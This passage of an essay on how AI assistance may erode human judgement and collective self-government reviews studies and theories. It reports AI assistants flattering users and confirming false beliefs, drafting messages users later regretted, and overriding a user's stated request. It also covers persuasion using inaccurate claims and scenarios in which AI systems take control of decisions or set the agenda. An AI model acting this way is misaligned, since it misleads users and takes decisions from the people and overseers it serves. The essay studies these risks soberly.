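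In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles and followed about 80 per cent of the wrong answers it gave them. They were also more confident in their answers than people working alone, though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

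In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and immediately told them whether they were right. These participants rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20 per cent among the others. At least some surrender is therefore a decision about effort, and people check more when they gain from it. Shaw and Nave also say that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

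The 80 per cent figure probably exaggerates how often the chatbot replaced people's own thinking. Many people reach the same wrong answers by themselves, so some participants may already have had the answer the chatbot gave. The experiments also took place within a single session. Following a wrong answer for a few minutes is closer to disempowerment, in which a person ends up with a false belief, than to deskilling, because she may still solve the next puzzle as well as before.

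People may not notice how AI affects their learning or judgement. Bastani's pupils did not realise that the ordinary chatbot had hurt their exam results. In "ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment", Sebastian Krügel and colleagues (2023) asked people whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants tended to follow the chatbot's advice, whichever side it took, but most said they would have given the same answer without it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice admit ignorance less often, even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for accuracy. But its questions were designed so that the AI was almost always wrong, and people might respond differently to a system that is usually right.

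In these studies, people failed to notice an influence or a mistake over hours or days, which is different from failing to notice a decline over ten years. Drivers may be better at noticing a decline. If people who depend on GPS rate their sense of direction as poor, at least some of them seem to know their limits, perhaps because they get lost whenever the battery dies. Ines has no similar test of her judgement, because if her assistant keeps choosing well, nothing goes wrong that would show her she could not have chosen well herself.

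### Whether judgement about ends is a skill

Nearly all of these studies used questions that had a right answer, such as whether a polyp was present or how much the ball cost. The exception is the moral dilemma experiment, which measured people's openness to advice rather than any loss of ability.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor extends Mill's idea to morality in "Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age" (2015). Following Aristotle, she holds that people become practically wise by acting repeatedly in situations that require it and learning from what happens. Someone might learn in this way to tell whether a grieving friend wants advice or company. Vallor thinks virtue requires such skills, though a person can have them and lack the will to use them.

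A technology that takes away chances to practise a skill could therefore cause people to lose it, much as automated machine tools once made machinists' craft redundant. One of Vallor's examples is robots that look after the old and the sick, which could spare people the experience that teaches them how to care for someone. But she does not think the loss is inevitable, because a robot that did the lifting might leave an exhausted daughter with more patience for her father.

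Practice does not always improve people morally. In "The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors", Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) compared ethicists with other professors on matters such as voting, giving to charity and answering students' emails. The ethicists generally behaved no better, although they think about morality for a living. Vallor could reply that moral skill comes from acting, and that ethicists mostly get practice in arguing about how to act.

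"Training for Wisdom" (Grossmann and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing judgement about ends. Participants kept a diary for a month about important events in their day. Those who wrote about themselves in the third person improved more at reasoning about conflicts with other people than those who wrote "I". They became readier to admit what they did not know and to consider other points of view. This suggests that people can train something like judgement, but that how they practise matters as well as how much, so years of making their own decisions may not be enough to improve it.

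To test Vallor's argument directly, researchers would need to find people who had handed over moral or personal decisions for months, take the help away, and compare them with people who had kept deciding for themselves. But judgement is hard to measure. Researchers can count missed polyps, but to show that Ines had chosen her way of life badly, they would need to know what a good choice would have been. They could count how many considerations she raises, or ask a year later whether she still stands by her choice. Both measures could mislead, because she might raise few considerations if she already knows what she wants, and poor judgement might lead her to stand by a bad choice.

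### The theory of autonomy surrender

In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of how people could lose such abilities without realising it. On their account, each time a person accepts an AI system's help, she notices the answer she gets but not the practice she misses, and the missed practice adds up.

Margondai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loss. Within a session, a person may slip from actively deciding into passively receiving information, but she can recover by reducing the flow of information and thinking for herself. Over weeks or years, she may lose the underlying competence, which only sustained practice will restore. They predict a "surrender threshold", past which she has less confidence in her own judgement, finds uncertainty harder to bear, is reluctant to switch the system off and finds it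 much harder to take a task back.

The most advanced cases have been called preference inversion. The term applies only when a person prefers to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it unaided to a set standard, and denies or discounts the loss. A retired accountant who lets software do his taxes does not qualify if he could still do them himself. A driver who knows she would be lost without GPS and thinks it a fair trade does not qualify either, because she acknowledges the loss.

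Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is untested, but they say what would refute it. The theory predicts that as people delegate more, their unaided performance will hold up for a while and then drop sharply, whereas simple skill decay would produce a steady fall. Researchers would have to look for the drop in each person separately, because people may reach their thresholds at different times, and averaging their results would then make many sudden drops look like a gradual decline. Each unaided test also gives the participant some practice, so testing people often enough to find the drop might prevent it.

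Margondai and colleagues accept that people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, but worry that a pilot or a doctor may need the skill before there is time to relearn it. Decisions about how to live are seldom so urgent. If Ines switched off her assistant at sixty, she could spend a year working out what she wanted and make some mistakes without causing a disaster.

The condition about denying the loss is harder to apply to judgement about ends than to flying. If a pilot denies that he has got worse, a simulator test can show whether he is right. But suppose Ines knows that she no longer decides how to live and says that this is no loss. Valdman would agree with her, and nobody would call his view a symptom. To avoid treating a philosophical disagreement as a disorder, the condition should depend only on whether she recognises that she has lost the ability, not on whether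 she minds.

### Writing, calculators and time to practise

Socrates raises a similar worry in Plato's *Phaedrus*, warning that writing will make people forgetful because they will trust marks on a page instead of their own memories. He may have been right about memory, since few people today could recite an epic. But writing also let people follow arguments too long to hold in mind, and hardly anyone would give up writing to get that memory back. Maps likewise spared travellers from memorising routes and let them plan journeys to places they had never seen.

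Calculators weakened pupils' skills less than many teachers feared. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills, except for nine- and ten-year-olds.

Something similar may happen with AI. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point to studies in which customer-service agents and professional writers worked faster with AI. They warn against assuming that the effort people save disappears. In a world of abundance, people would have more free time than any earlier generation. They could spend it on friendship, politics, novels and long arguments about how to live, all of which exercise judgement about ends.

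Margondai and colleagues give three reasons why AI might differ from earlier tools. A calculator replaces one narrow function, whereas AI can replace analysis, evaluation and decision. Companies often design AI products to keep people using them. Many AI systems also learn about their users, so the system gets better at a task while its user gets less practice. The commercial reason does not apply to the machines in the five premises, which serve their users. Learning about a user is not harmful in itself, since good teachers learn about their students. The difference in scope is more serious. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison. It reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned, and argues that calculators and search engines had left the reasoning to the student.

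Earlier tools freed people's attention for something more important. People using a calculator still decide what to calculate, and people using a map still decide where to go. If they also handed over the question of what is worth doing, it is hard to say what their attention would be freed for. In an essay in Social Europe, an academic says he had taken comfort in the idea that AI would carry out tasks while people did the imagining, and that judgement, taste and values would remain human. He lost faith in this division of labour when a chatbot began suggesting better ways to frame his questions and telling him what else he ought to look into.

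Having more free time would not guarantee that people practise making decisions. If people learn from decisions that can go wrong, abundance would give them fewer chances to learn. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial had more leisure, but nobody measured whether they became better at deciding how to spend it.

The ability to choose how to live may survive generations of little practice. For centuries, most people followed plans of life set by custom, parents or priests, as Mill complained, yet many of their grandchildren learned to choose when they moved to cities or entered new professions. A few decades of AI assistants might therefore not destroy the ability. But the people who moved to cities could learn from neighbours who already made such choices, and a society in which everybody delegates might have no such neighbours.

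### When a whole society stops learning

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how a society could lose its shared knowledge even when everyone uses good advice sensibly. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both. When a doctor works hard on a case, she learns about her patient and, as a by-product, adds a little to what all doctors know. But she benefits only from what she learns about her patient. If an AI system tells her that, she has less reason to work hard, and the shared stock of knowledge stops growing while old knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

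In the model, X measures how accurate general knowledge is, e is a person's effort, and τ is the accuracy of the AI system's advice. Her accuracy about her own case is

Y = σ⁻² + λe + τ,

where σ⁻² is the accuracy she starts with and λ is how much her effort teaches her. G(X) and G(Y) are the chances that she gets the general and the particular question right. Her reward for getting both right is proportional to G(X) × G(Y), so excellent advice about her case is worth nothing if general knowledge is zero. Effort costs her e^α/α. She increases it until the extra benefit equals the extra cost:

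Δ · G(X) · λ · g(Y) = e^(α−1).

Here Δ is the additional value of getting both questions right, and g(Y) is how much a little more accuracy improves her chances. Better advice raises Y, which makes further accuracy less useful, so she makes less effort. The next generation then inherits

Xₜ₊₁ = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(Xₜ + κeₜ)],

where κ measures how well society pools what people learn and Σ² how fast the world changes.

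The outcome depends heavily on α, which determines how sharply people cut their effort when the extra benefit of effort falls. If that benefit falls by a tenth, people reduce their effort by a tenth when α is 2, but by about two-fifths when α is 1.2.

This matters most when general knowledge is already scarce. Halving that knowledge then cuts the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter of its former level. If α is 2, people's actual effort falls only to about 71 per cent, so knowledge recovers. If α is 1.2, their effort falls to about 18 per cent, and as knowledge shrinks, they eventually do too little to maintain it. Below the dividing line, an α of 1.25, a society may settle at a high level of knowledge or lose it all, depending on where it starts. More accurate AI makes that loss more likely, and inevitable beyond a certain accuracy.

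Society can therefore be better off with AI that is less accurate than engineers could make it. A summary from the MIT Stone Center describes the corresponding policy of temporarily banning AI agents while public knowledge recovers, then permanently capping their accuracy. Better pooling of what people learn helps in every version of the model, and seems much easier to defend to a patient than a cap on accuracy.

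The model shows only that such a collapse is possible. Kallel and El Louadi stress that Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how sharply people cut their effort, and that the model does not let people redirect that effort to other useful work. The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. The number of questions posted there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But programmers may have been working through the same problems in private.

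In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who make one choice and disappear, leaving no older people to pass on what they know. The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This is implausible in medicine for the excellent machines in premise 1, because they could do the research themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues relax the assumption in an extension, where knowledge can still fall a long way but no longer reaches zero.

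It is more plausible for judgement about ends, though Acemoglu and colleagues do not apply their model to such judgement. A machine could test a drug, but it has to rely on people to learn what giving up a career for botany is like. People would still live the lives their assistants chose, and could tell others how those lives turned out. Nadia could warn her friends that she hated the course, whoever picked it, but she could not tell them how to weigh a year of botany against a year of travel, because she never weighed them herself.

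## What people hand over to AI assistants now

Nadia and Ines are invented, but many real people already ask AI systems whether they behaved badly, whether to leave a partner and how to word a breakup message. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such requests in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025.

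### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements do not fit her own values, or her actions go against those values. The technology news site The Decoder describes a case that could involve all three. Someone having relationship trouble asks Claude whether her partner is manipulative. If Claude agrees without asking more, she may form a false belief. If it tells her to put protecting herself ahead of talking, it may displace what she cares about. If it drafts an angry message and she sends it word for word, she may have done something she would not have done on her own.

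This definition is narrower than having power or options. A prisoner can be empowered if he understands his circumstances and acts on his own values. Walter, the contented servant, would not count as disempowered either, as long as he sees his position clearly and service is one of his deep commitments. The definition resembles Enoch's non-alienation with a requirement of true beliefs added, and it leaves out sovereignty.

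Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what a user values or what she did afterwards. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls both the prescription and much of what the patient understands about his own health. The doctor could therefore mislead the patient, but most doctors don't. Similarly, a conversation with high potential for disempowerment need not have harmed anyone.

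To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations. A small model first removed those with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims, leaving about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one none, mild, moderate or severe on three measures.

| Measure | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Conversations behind the study's summaries of moderate and severe cases | Signs that it actually happened |
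|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | 7,200 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Delegated value judgements | The user treats the AI's moral judgement as better than her own | 1 in 2,100 | 7,883 | None found |
| Outsourced value-laden actions | The user hands over many decisions in several parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 13,172 | 1 in 5,600 |

Anthropic reported that mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations on each measure. Severe cases of outsourced actions, in which people let Claude run their lives, are rarer than severe cases on the other measures. But outsourced actions appear to be the most common once moderate cases are included, such as letting Claude handle a particular breakup or job application.

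The overall rates are low partly because so many people use Claude for programming. Software development made up about 40 per cent of conversations, and fewer than 1 per cent of those had moderate or severe potential on any measure. The figure was about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent for health and for society and culture. The study also left out delegation that had nothing to do with values, so it counted a student who had Claude write an ethics essay but not one who had it write a science essay. The study is therefore more relevant to premise 2 than a count of all delegation would be, because the disputed part of that premise is about choosing aims.

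The exact rates are uncertain. As a check, one person labelled 50 conversations by hand. Opus gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. That is reasonable agreement, but 50 conversations are too few to measure the small error rates that matter when the cases being counted are so rare. If Opus wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of belief, about two-thirds of the severe cases of this kind would be mistakes. The first, smaller model also made errors in the other direction, discarding about 12 per cent of the conversations it should have passed on.

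*Who's in Charge?* has four authors, two of whom worked at Anthropic, and it used an Anthropic model to judge Anthropic's own product, Claude. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, accepted the paper as a poster in 2026. The researchers published their prompts so that others could repeat the analysis on other assistants. Until someone does, the rates apply only to Claude, since other assistants may have different users and behave differently.

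The rates are also per conversation, whereas the argument about agency is about people. Someone who has 500 conversations a year would have roughly a one in five chance of at least one severe case of delegated value judgement if such cases fell at random, but they almost certainly do not. A few people may account for most of them, which would make the risk lower than this estimate for most users and much higher for a minority. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell how the cases were distributed among users.

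### Who asks, and who regrets it

Users mostly started the delegation themselves. When they left a value judgement to Claude, nearly all of them asked for a verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong, and few objected to the answer. Claude called people who were not in the conversation toxic or narcissistic. For dating, it wrote complete messages, specified the emojis and told users how many hours to wait before replying, and users then came back to ask what to say next.

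Distorted beliefs usually developed when Claude agreed too readily with something the user already suspected, and the user then built on that agreement. Claude seldom invented anything itself. Some conversations continued this way for 50 exchanges, until the user believed a technical glitch was evidence of surveillance. By contrast, users' delegation of judgements and actions more often stayed at the same level throughout a conversation.

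One group of about 50 users sent relatives, partners or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it immediately. Some said that the message "wasn't me". Each user made the final decision to send the message, so they kept their sovereignty in the minimal sense, but their actions no longer fit their values.

By contrast, most users who had acted on a false belief that Claude had confirmed, for example by ending a relationship, kept believing it. This supports the first half of premise 5, that the loss is hard to notice, at least for beliefs. It also means the figures in the last column of the table are probably too low, because they include only people who returned to the same conversation and revealed what happened.

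### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied trends using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues consider several explanations for the increase. People did start bringing more personal problems to Claude, but the rates also rose within personal subjects, so this can't fully explain it. Users may also have come to trust Claude more and told it more about their troubles. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about the time of the sharpest rise, but the increase went on for months, whereas a change in the models alone should have produced a sudden jump.

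The least worrying explanation for the rise is that the mix of people giving ratings changed. As models get better at coding, fewer users give a thumbs-down over code that didn't run, so conversations about relationships make up a larger share of the rated conversations. This could account for part of the rise. The data cannot rule it out, so they are weak evidence that people in general are delegating more.

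### Why users liked the conversations the study flagged

In the same ratings, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. This held for all three measures and is the finding that matters most for the five premises. The exception was conversations in which users had acted on Claude's words and showed signs of regret, which received a thumbs-up much less often than average.

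Developers use ratings like these to train preference models, which score replies in place of human judges. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over and had Claude write 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering. Its scores thus favoured such replies less than users' ratings would suggest, but did not reliably penalise them.

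One of the study's examples shows how hard it is to say what a good reply is. A user with a report due at five has not eaten by one o'clock, can't think straight, and asks the AI to just decide. One reply tells the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows best, and asks which option sounds more doable. The study classes the first reply as supporting disempowerment, but the preference model rated it higher. Many people would prefer it too. The user had already decided to finish the report and wanted help with how to do it.

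The researchers consider two interpretations of the users' ratings. A thumbs-up may record only how someone feels at that moment, in which case training on it rewards an assistant for pleasing people in ways they may later regret. Alternatively, people may have a robust desire to defer, which the ratings accurately reflect.

The cases of regret favour the first reading, but they are a biased sample, because people are more likely to regret a message that went badly and have little reason to go back and comment on one that went well. In the experiment by Bartling and colleagues, participants gave up money to keep control of a decision, which counts against the second reading. However, they were dealing with another person, and some people may mind less about deferring to a machine. To separate the readings, researchers could ask users to rate the same conversations again after a month. Lower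 ratings would mean that users had first rated the conversations too early, while stable ratings would make it harder to deny that they wanted what they got.

What developers should do depends on which reading is right. If early ratings are the problem, they can collect later ones. If people truly want to defer, an assistant that keeps handing their questions back overrules them for the sake of their autonomy. Either reading makes it more likely that people will hand over more choices, as predicted in premise 2, but for a different reason from the one given there. Users liked having Claude choose, though nothing in the study suggests that it chose better than they would have.

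### Whether losing a skill is disempowering

Sharma and colleagues argue that people can lose skills without being disempowered. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a GPS device has lost a skill, but she still knows where she is and gets where she wants to go. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, sense what matters to them, or act on what matters to them.

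The claim is right about star navigation, and it usefully corrects the idea that every lost skill is a tragedy. But it depends on the replacement being available. If the experienced Polish doctors really did become worse at finding growths without AI, they could still see accurately whenever the system was on, and were disempowered only when it was off. A doctor could move in and out of disempowerment several times a week without any change in her abilities. This use of "situational" is consistent, but it hides how vulnerable she has become to losing the system.

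Losing judgement about ends is a harder case. Suppose Ines can no longer judge which ends to pursue, but her perfect assistant still gives her true information and arranges a life that fits her values. She seems to be doing well by the definition, because it concerns outcomes and not capacities. But Sharma and colleagues also hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI risks disempowering users if it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, however good its intentions. By that standard Ines may be disempowered, because she no longer discovers her values for herself.

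They make an exception for skills that people need to sense what matters. Judging which ends to pursue is such a skill, so the exception probably decides the case against Ines's assistant. The comparison with GPS therefore supports delegating means but gives little support for delegating ends. The study could not have detected a loss of this skill, because a single conversation doesn't show what someone could have worked out alone.

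### Experiments on influence

The study only observed people, so it cannot show that Claude caused anything. People who ask an AI whether they are good may have consulted horoscopes about it before. Randomised experiments can separate the assistant's effects from the traits of the people who choose to use it.

In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest arguments for one side. Those people had not asked the assistant what to think, but their posts leaned towards its side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. In the terms of *Who's in Charge?*, the posts were distorted actions, but the survey suggests that the assistant also influenced people's opinions.

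Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested flattery in two experiments with about 1,600 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system. Those whose AI took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its replies more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This result is the best support for the first reading of the thumbs-up ratings, because the researchers changed only the flattery and the ratings went up. The findings also suggest that flattery can harm the other person in the conflict, who may not get an apology, and users' ratings would not record that harm.

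An assistant can also change people's actions by altering what they asked for. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment with 360 participants in which an assistant was asked for a cancellation letter but, because of earlier exchanges, wrote one that only suspended the arrangement. Three-quarters sent it, including 11 people who said at the end that they still wanted to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted instead, fewer people completed the task, but those who did sent the letter they had asked for. Open resistance is more annoying, but it lets the user know there is a disagreement.

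The largest of these experiments tested deliberate persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had nearly 7,000 people hold text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which. In three of the four studies, the conversation was about a British policy question, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points, elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3, and AI systems by about 13. The debaters remained less persuasive than the AI even after being coached with it.

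The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Making more factual claims was more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. This complicates the idea that someone won over by argument holds a view of their own, because participants could answer the arguments but could not tell which were true.

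In the fourth study, the AI also beat professional fundraisers at getting people to give part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised them by less than 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on willingness to donate. A single conversation therefore does little to form a lasting opinion, let alone a lasting desire. But people may talk to an assistant every day, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, so the results show what such a system can do for whoever directs it, but not that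 an assistant serving its user would try to persuade that user.

### Delegation out of distress

Everyone in these studies lived with ordinary scarcity. In *Who's in Charge?*, about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as abuse, bereavement or financial collapse. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more likely the conversation was to have moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Such potential was also more likely when users were emotionally attached to Claude or said they could not get through the day without it.

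If people hand over their judgement mainly because they are overwhelmed, they might do so less under abundance. A woman who no longer fears eviction has one less reason to ask an AI assistant whether to shower or eat first. But abundance would not prevent bereavement or heartbreak, and relationships are already the subject on which people most often let Claude judge or act for them.

People may also delegate because it is easy and pleasant, as the ratings suggest. Abundance would not reduce that motive, and better assistants would strengthen it. A useful study would follow people with money worries and people of similar age and temperament without them over several years, to see which group lets an assistant make more of its personal decisions.

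## Self-government when systems make collective decisions

People who let Claude word their breakup messages are delegating their own affairs and can stop whenever they like, but nobody can take back a collective decision alone. Suppose Ruth uses no AI assistant and thinks hard about her work, her friends and what she reads. In her town, AI systems draft the budget, rank patients on the hospital waiting list and direct the police, and the elected councillors approve whatever the systems send them. Ruth has a great deal of self-determination in her own life, but she and her neighbours no longer govern the town.

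Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research organisation RAND, studies how AI could erode people's power to shape the future together. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he says that his own agency has grown with AI because he can now build apps and simulations he never thought he could. Personal agency can grow while collective power shrinks, since being able to build an app gives nobody a say over a budget. Tocqueville feared that people who stopped directing their small affairs would choose their rulers badly. Ruth still manages hers well, but this does not help her because the rulers she chooses decide very little.

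### Why institutions serve people

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that a people could lose control of its common affairs without a coup by humans or machines. They say large institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or buying from a rival, and partly because institutions need people. This need protects people even when officials care nothing for them. A company has to offer wages that workers will accept. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, who may evade taxes, resign or refuse to shoot if it treats them badly enough.

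Institutions no longer need people's work once machines can do it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push institutions into replacing people, even when leaders would rather not. CBS News illustrates this with a hammer company whose boss has known the workers' families for years and wants to keep the workers. A competitor buys robots, customers choose the cheaper hammers, and the boss has to dismiss everyone or close. States face similar pressure from one another, because an army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't.

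The losses also reinforce one another. As wages shrink, people have less money to support parties and newspapers. Companies that run on AI can spend more on lobbying for looser rules, and widespread machine-made news and entertainment may make the change seem natural. Elections may continue, but voters have less and less power to enforce the results.

Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction, because human welfare takes a lot of resources and the institutions controlling them would have no reason to spend them on people. A milder outcome is more relevant to post-scarcity. If machines make food and housing almost free, a government could keep all its citizens comfortable at very little expense while giving them no say in anything.

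This could happen with machines that work as intended. The systems used by a tax office or a general may serve them faithfully. If AI serves its user, Ruth's own assistant, if she had one, would not work against her, but an institution that no longer needs her still could.

Kulveit compares such governments to oil states. He told CBS News that oil states are often authoritarian because their rulers can raise money without taxing most of the population. Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross, in "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen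 Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil wealth did make it harder for dictatorships to become democracies once governments took over the industry and its profits. Before the 1970s, foreign companies had kept much of the profit.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Kulveit's. Money that rulers receive without taxing anyone seems to help existing dictators stay in power, but it need not turn a democracy into a dictatorship. Norway was a democracy long before it struck oil in 1969, and still is. The comparison with oil states also understates the danger, because even the richest of them needs people to staff its police and army, and a state that automated those forces would not.

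### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios largely leave out opposition. He credits Kulveit and colleagues with covering economics, politics and culture as well as technology, but thinks they still treat technology as the driving force and people as passive. In their scenario, feedback only makes matters worse. In real societies, people notice what is happening, form movements and countermovements, and sometimes change course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

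People also react to what they believe is coming. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to and rush to withdraw their money. He argues that the expectation of extremely powerful AI could likewise set off an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before such AI exists. If his objection is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but the future looks no safer, because the upheaval could include serious conflict.

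A defender of Kulveit and colleagues can reply that opposition needs a means of pressure. Strikes and mutinies work because employers need workers and rulers need soldiers. If the argument is right, both weaken as automation spreads, so resistance would be most effective early, when the losses are small and hard to see. Jedlička's objection is strong for the near future but weaker for a society that has relied on automation for a generation.

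In democracies, voting also gives some power to people whose work is not needed. Most pensioners neither work nor fight, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But a politician who wanted to ignore an election would need help from police officers, clerks and judges, who might refuse. If machines did those jobs, whoever commanded the machines could ignore the result without anyone else's help.

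AI might also give ordinary people new ways to apply pressure. If everyone had a loyal AI representative to read each bill, explain its effects and argue on their behalf, they might see the loss coming and organise against it. This would help, but people could become more capable and still lose influence, because governments and corporations would have AI systems too, with more computing power and better information. A corporation's systems could also pursue a single aim, whereas millions of personal representatives would first have to agree on one.

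### Measuring who can still decide

The mathematician Alvin Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make this kind of loss measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. In that theory, a coalition is decisive between two options if the group must choose whichever one all the coalition's members prefer, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive.

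Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways people could lose power: fewer humans may take part in decisions, AI systems may join the groups that decide, or AI systems may control the agenda by shaping which options reach the people who choose.

A hypothetical five-member council that decides by majority vote illustrates the measures. Any three members can carry a vote, so there are ten minimal winning coalitions.

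| Members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Three humans, two AI systems | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Two humans, three AI systems | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Replacing human members with AI systems changes who is in the coalitions but not their number or size. With two AI members, the three humans can still get their way without help if they all agree. After one more replacement, the two remaining humans always need support from an AI member, while the three AI members can get their way without human support if they all agree.

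If the three AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike, they decide everything in practice, even though counting seats would still give ten coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux mathematically identify this end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The council could also reach it without any AI members, by shrinking to one person.

A single decisive coalition is not always dangerous. A jury that must be unanimous has only one, made up of all twelve jurors, so each juror has a veto. The danger depends on who belongs to the coalition, so the measure of membership matters more than the other two measures.

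According to RAND, people might be unable to leave the end state for several reasons. The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skill to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be complicated and expensive. The last two reasons could apply even if the AI systems were willing to give up power, so they better support premise 5, that the loss is hard to reverse.

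Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers test AI systems for their effects on human decision-making, as they already do for dangerous capabilities. For government, the military and critical infrastructure, they want policymakers to consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. They also want organisations to track who belongs to these coalitions and check whether they could restore human decision-making if necessary. RAND is developing "agency audits" for governments, companies and researchers. Boudreaux suggests monitoring how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions one system handles.

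Some of these signs are ambiguous. Officials might override a system less often because it has improved or because they have stopped paying attention. Requiring a minimum number of humans can protect their formal authority while leaving real authority with the system whose recommendations they approve. Checking whether people could take over again is more informative, because it tests directly whether the loss is reversible. If a town could not run its own waiting list for a month without the system, for example, it would know that it could not easily take back control.

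### Choosing the options

Agenda control is the route people are least likely to notice. This example uses a puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Three councillors have money for one project, either a clinic (A), a library (B) or a park (C).

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | A | B | C |
| Beth | B | C | A |
| Carlos | C | A | B |

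An AI system shortlists two of three options for a council made up of Amir, Beth and Carlos. If it offers A and B, A wins because Amir and Carlos prefer it. If it offers B and C, Amir and Beth choose B. If it offers C and A, Beth and Carlos choose C. Whoever chooses the shortlist therefore decides the winner without voting, even though the councillors vote honestly and the majority wins every time.

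Any two councillors can still carry any vote they hold, so an auditor who looked only at the voting would find nothing wrong. She would have to ask where the shortlist came from. Putting all three projects to a vote would not help if the system also set the order. It could get the clinic chosen by putting the library against the park first. The library would win and then lose to the clinic. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when voters disagree about several issues at once, someone who controls the sequence of votes can usually get almost any result, even if everyone votes honestly.

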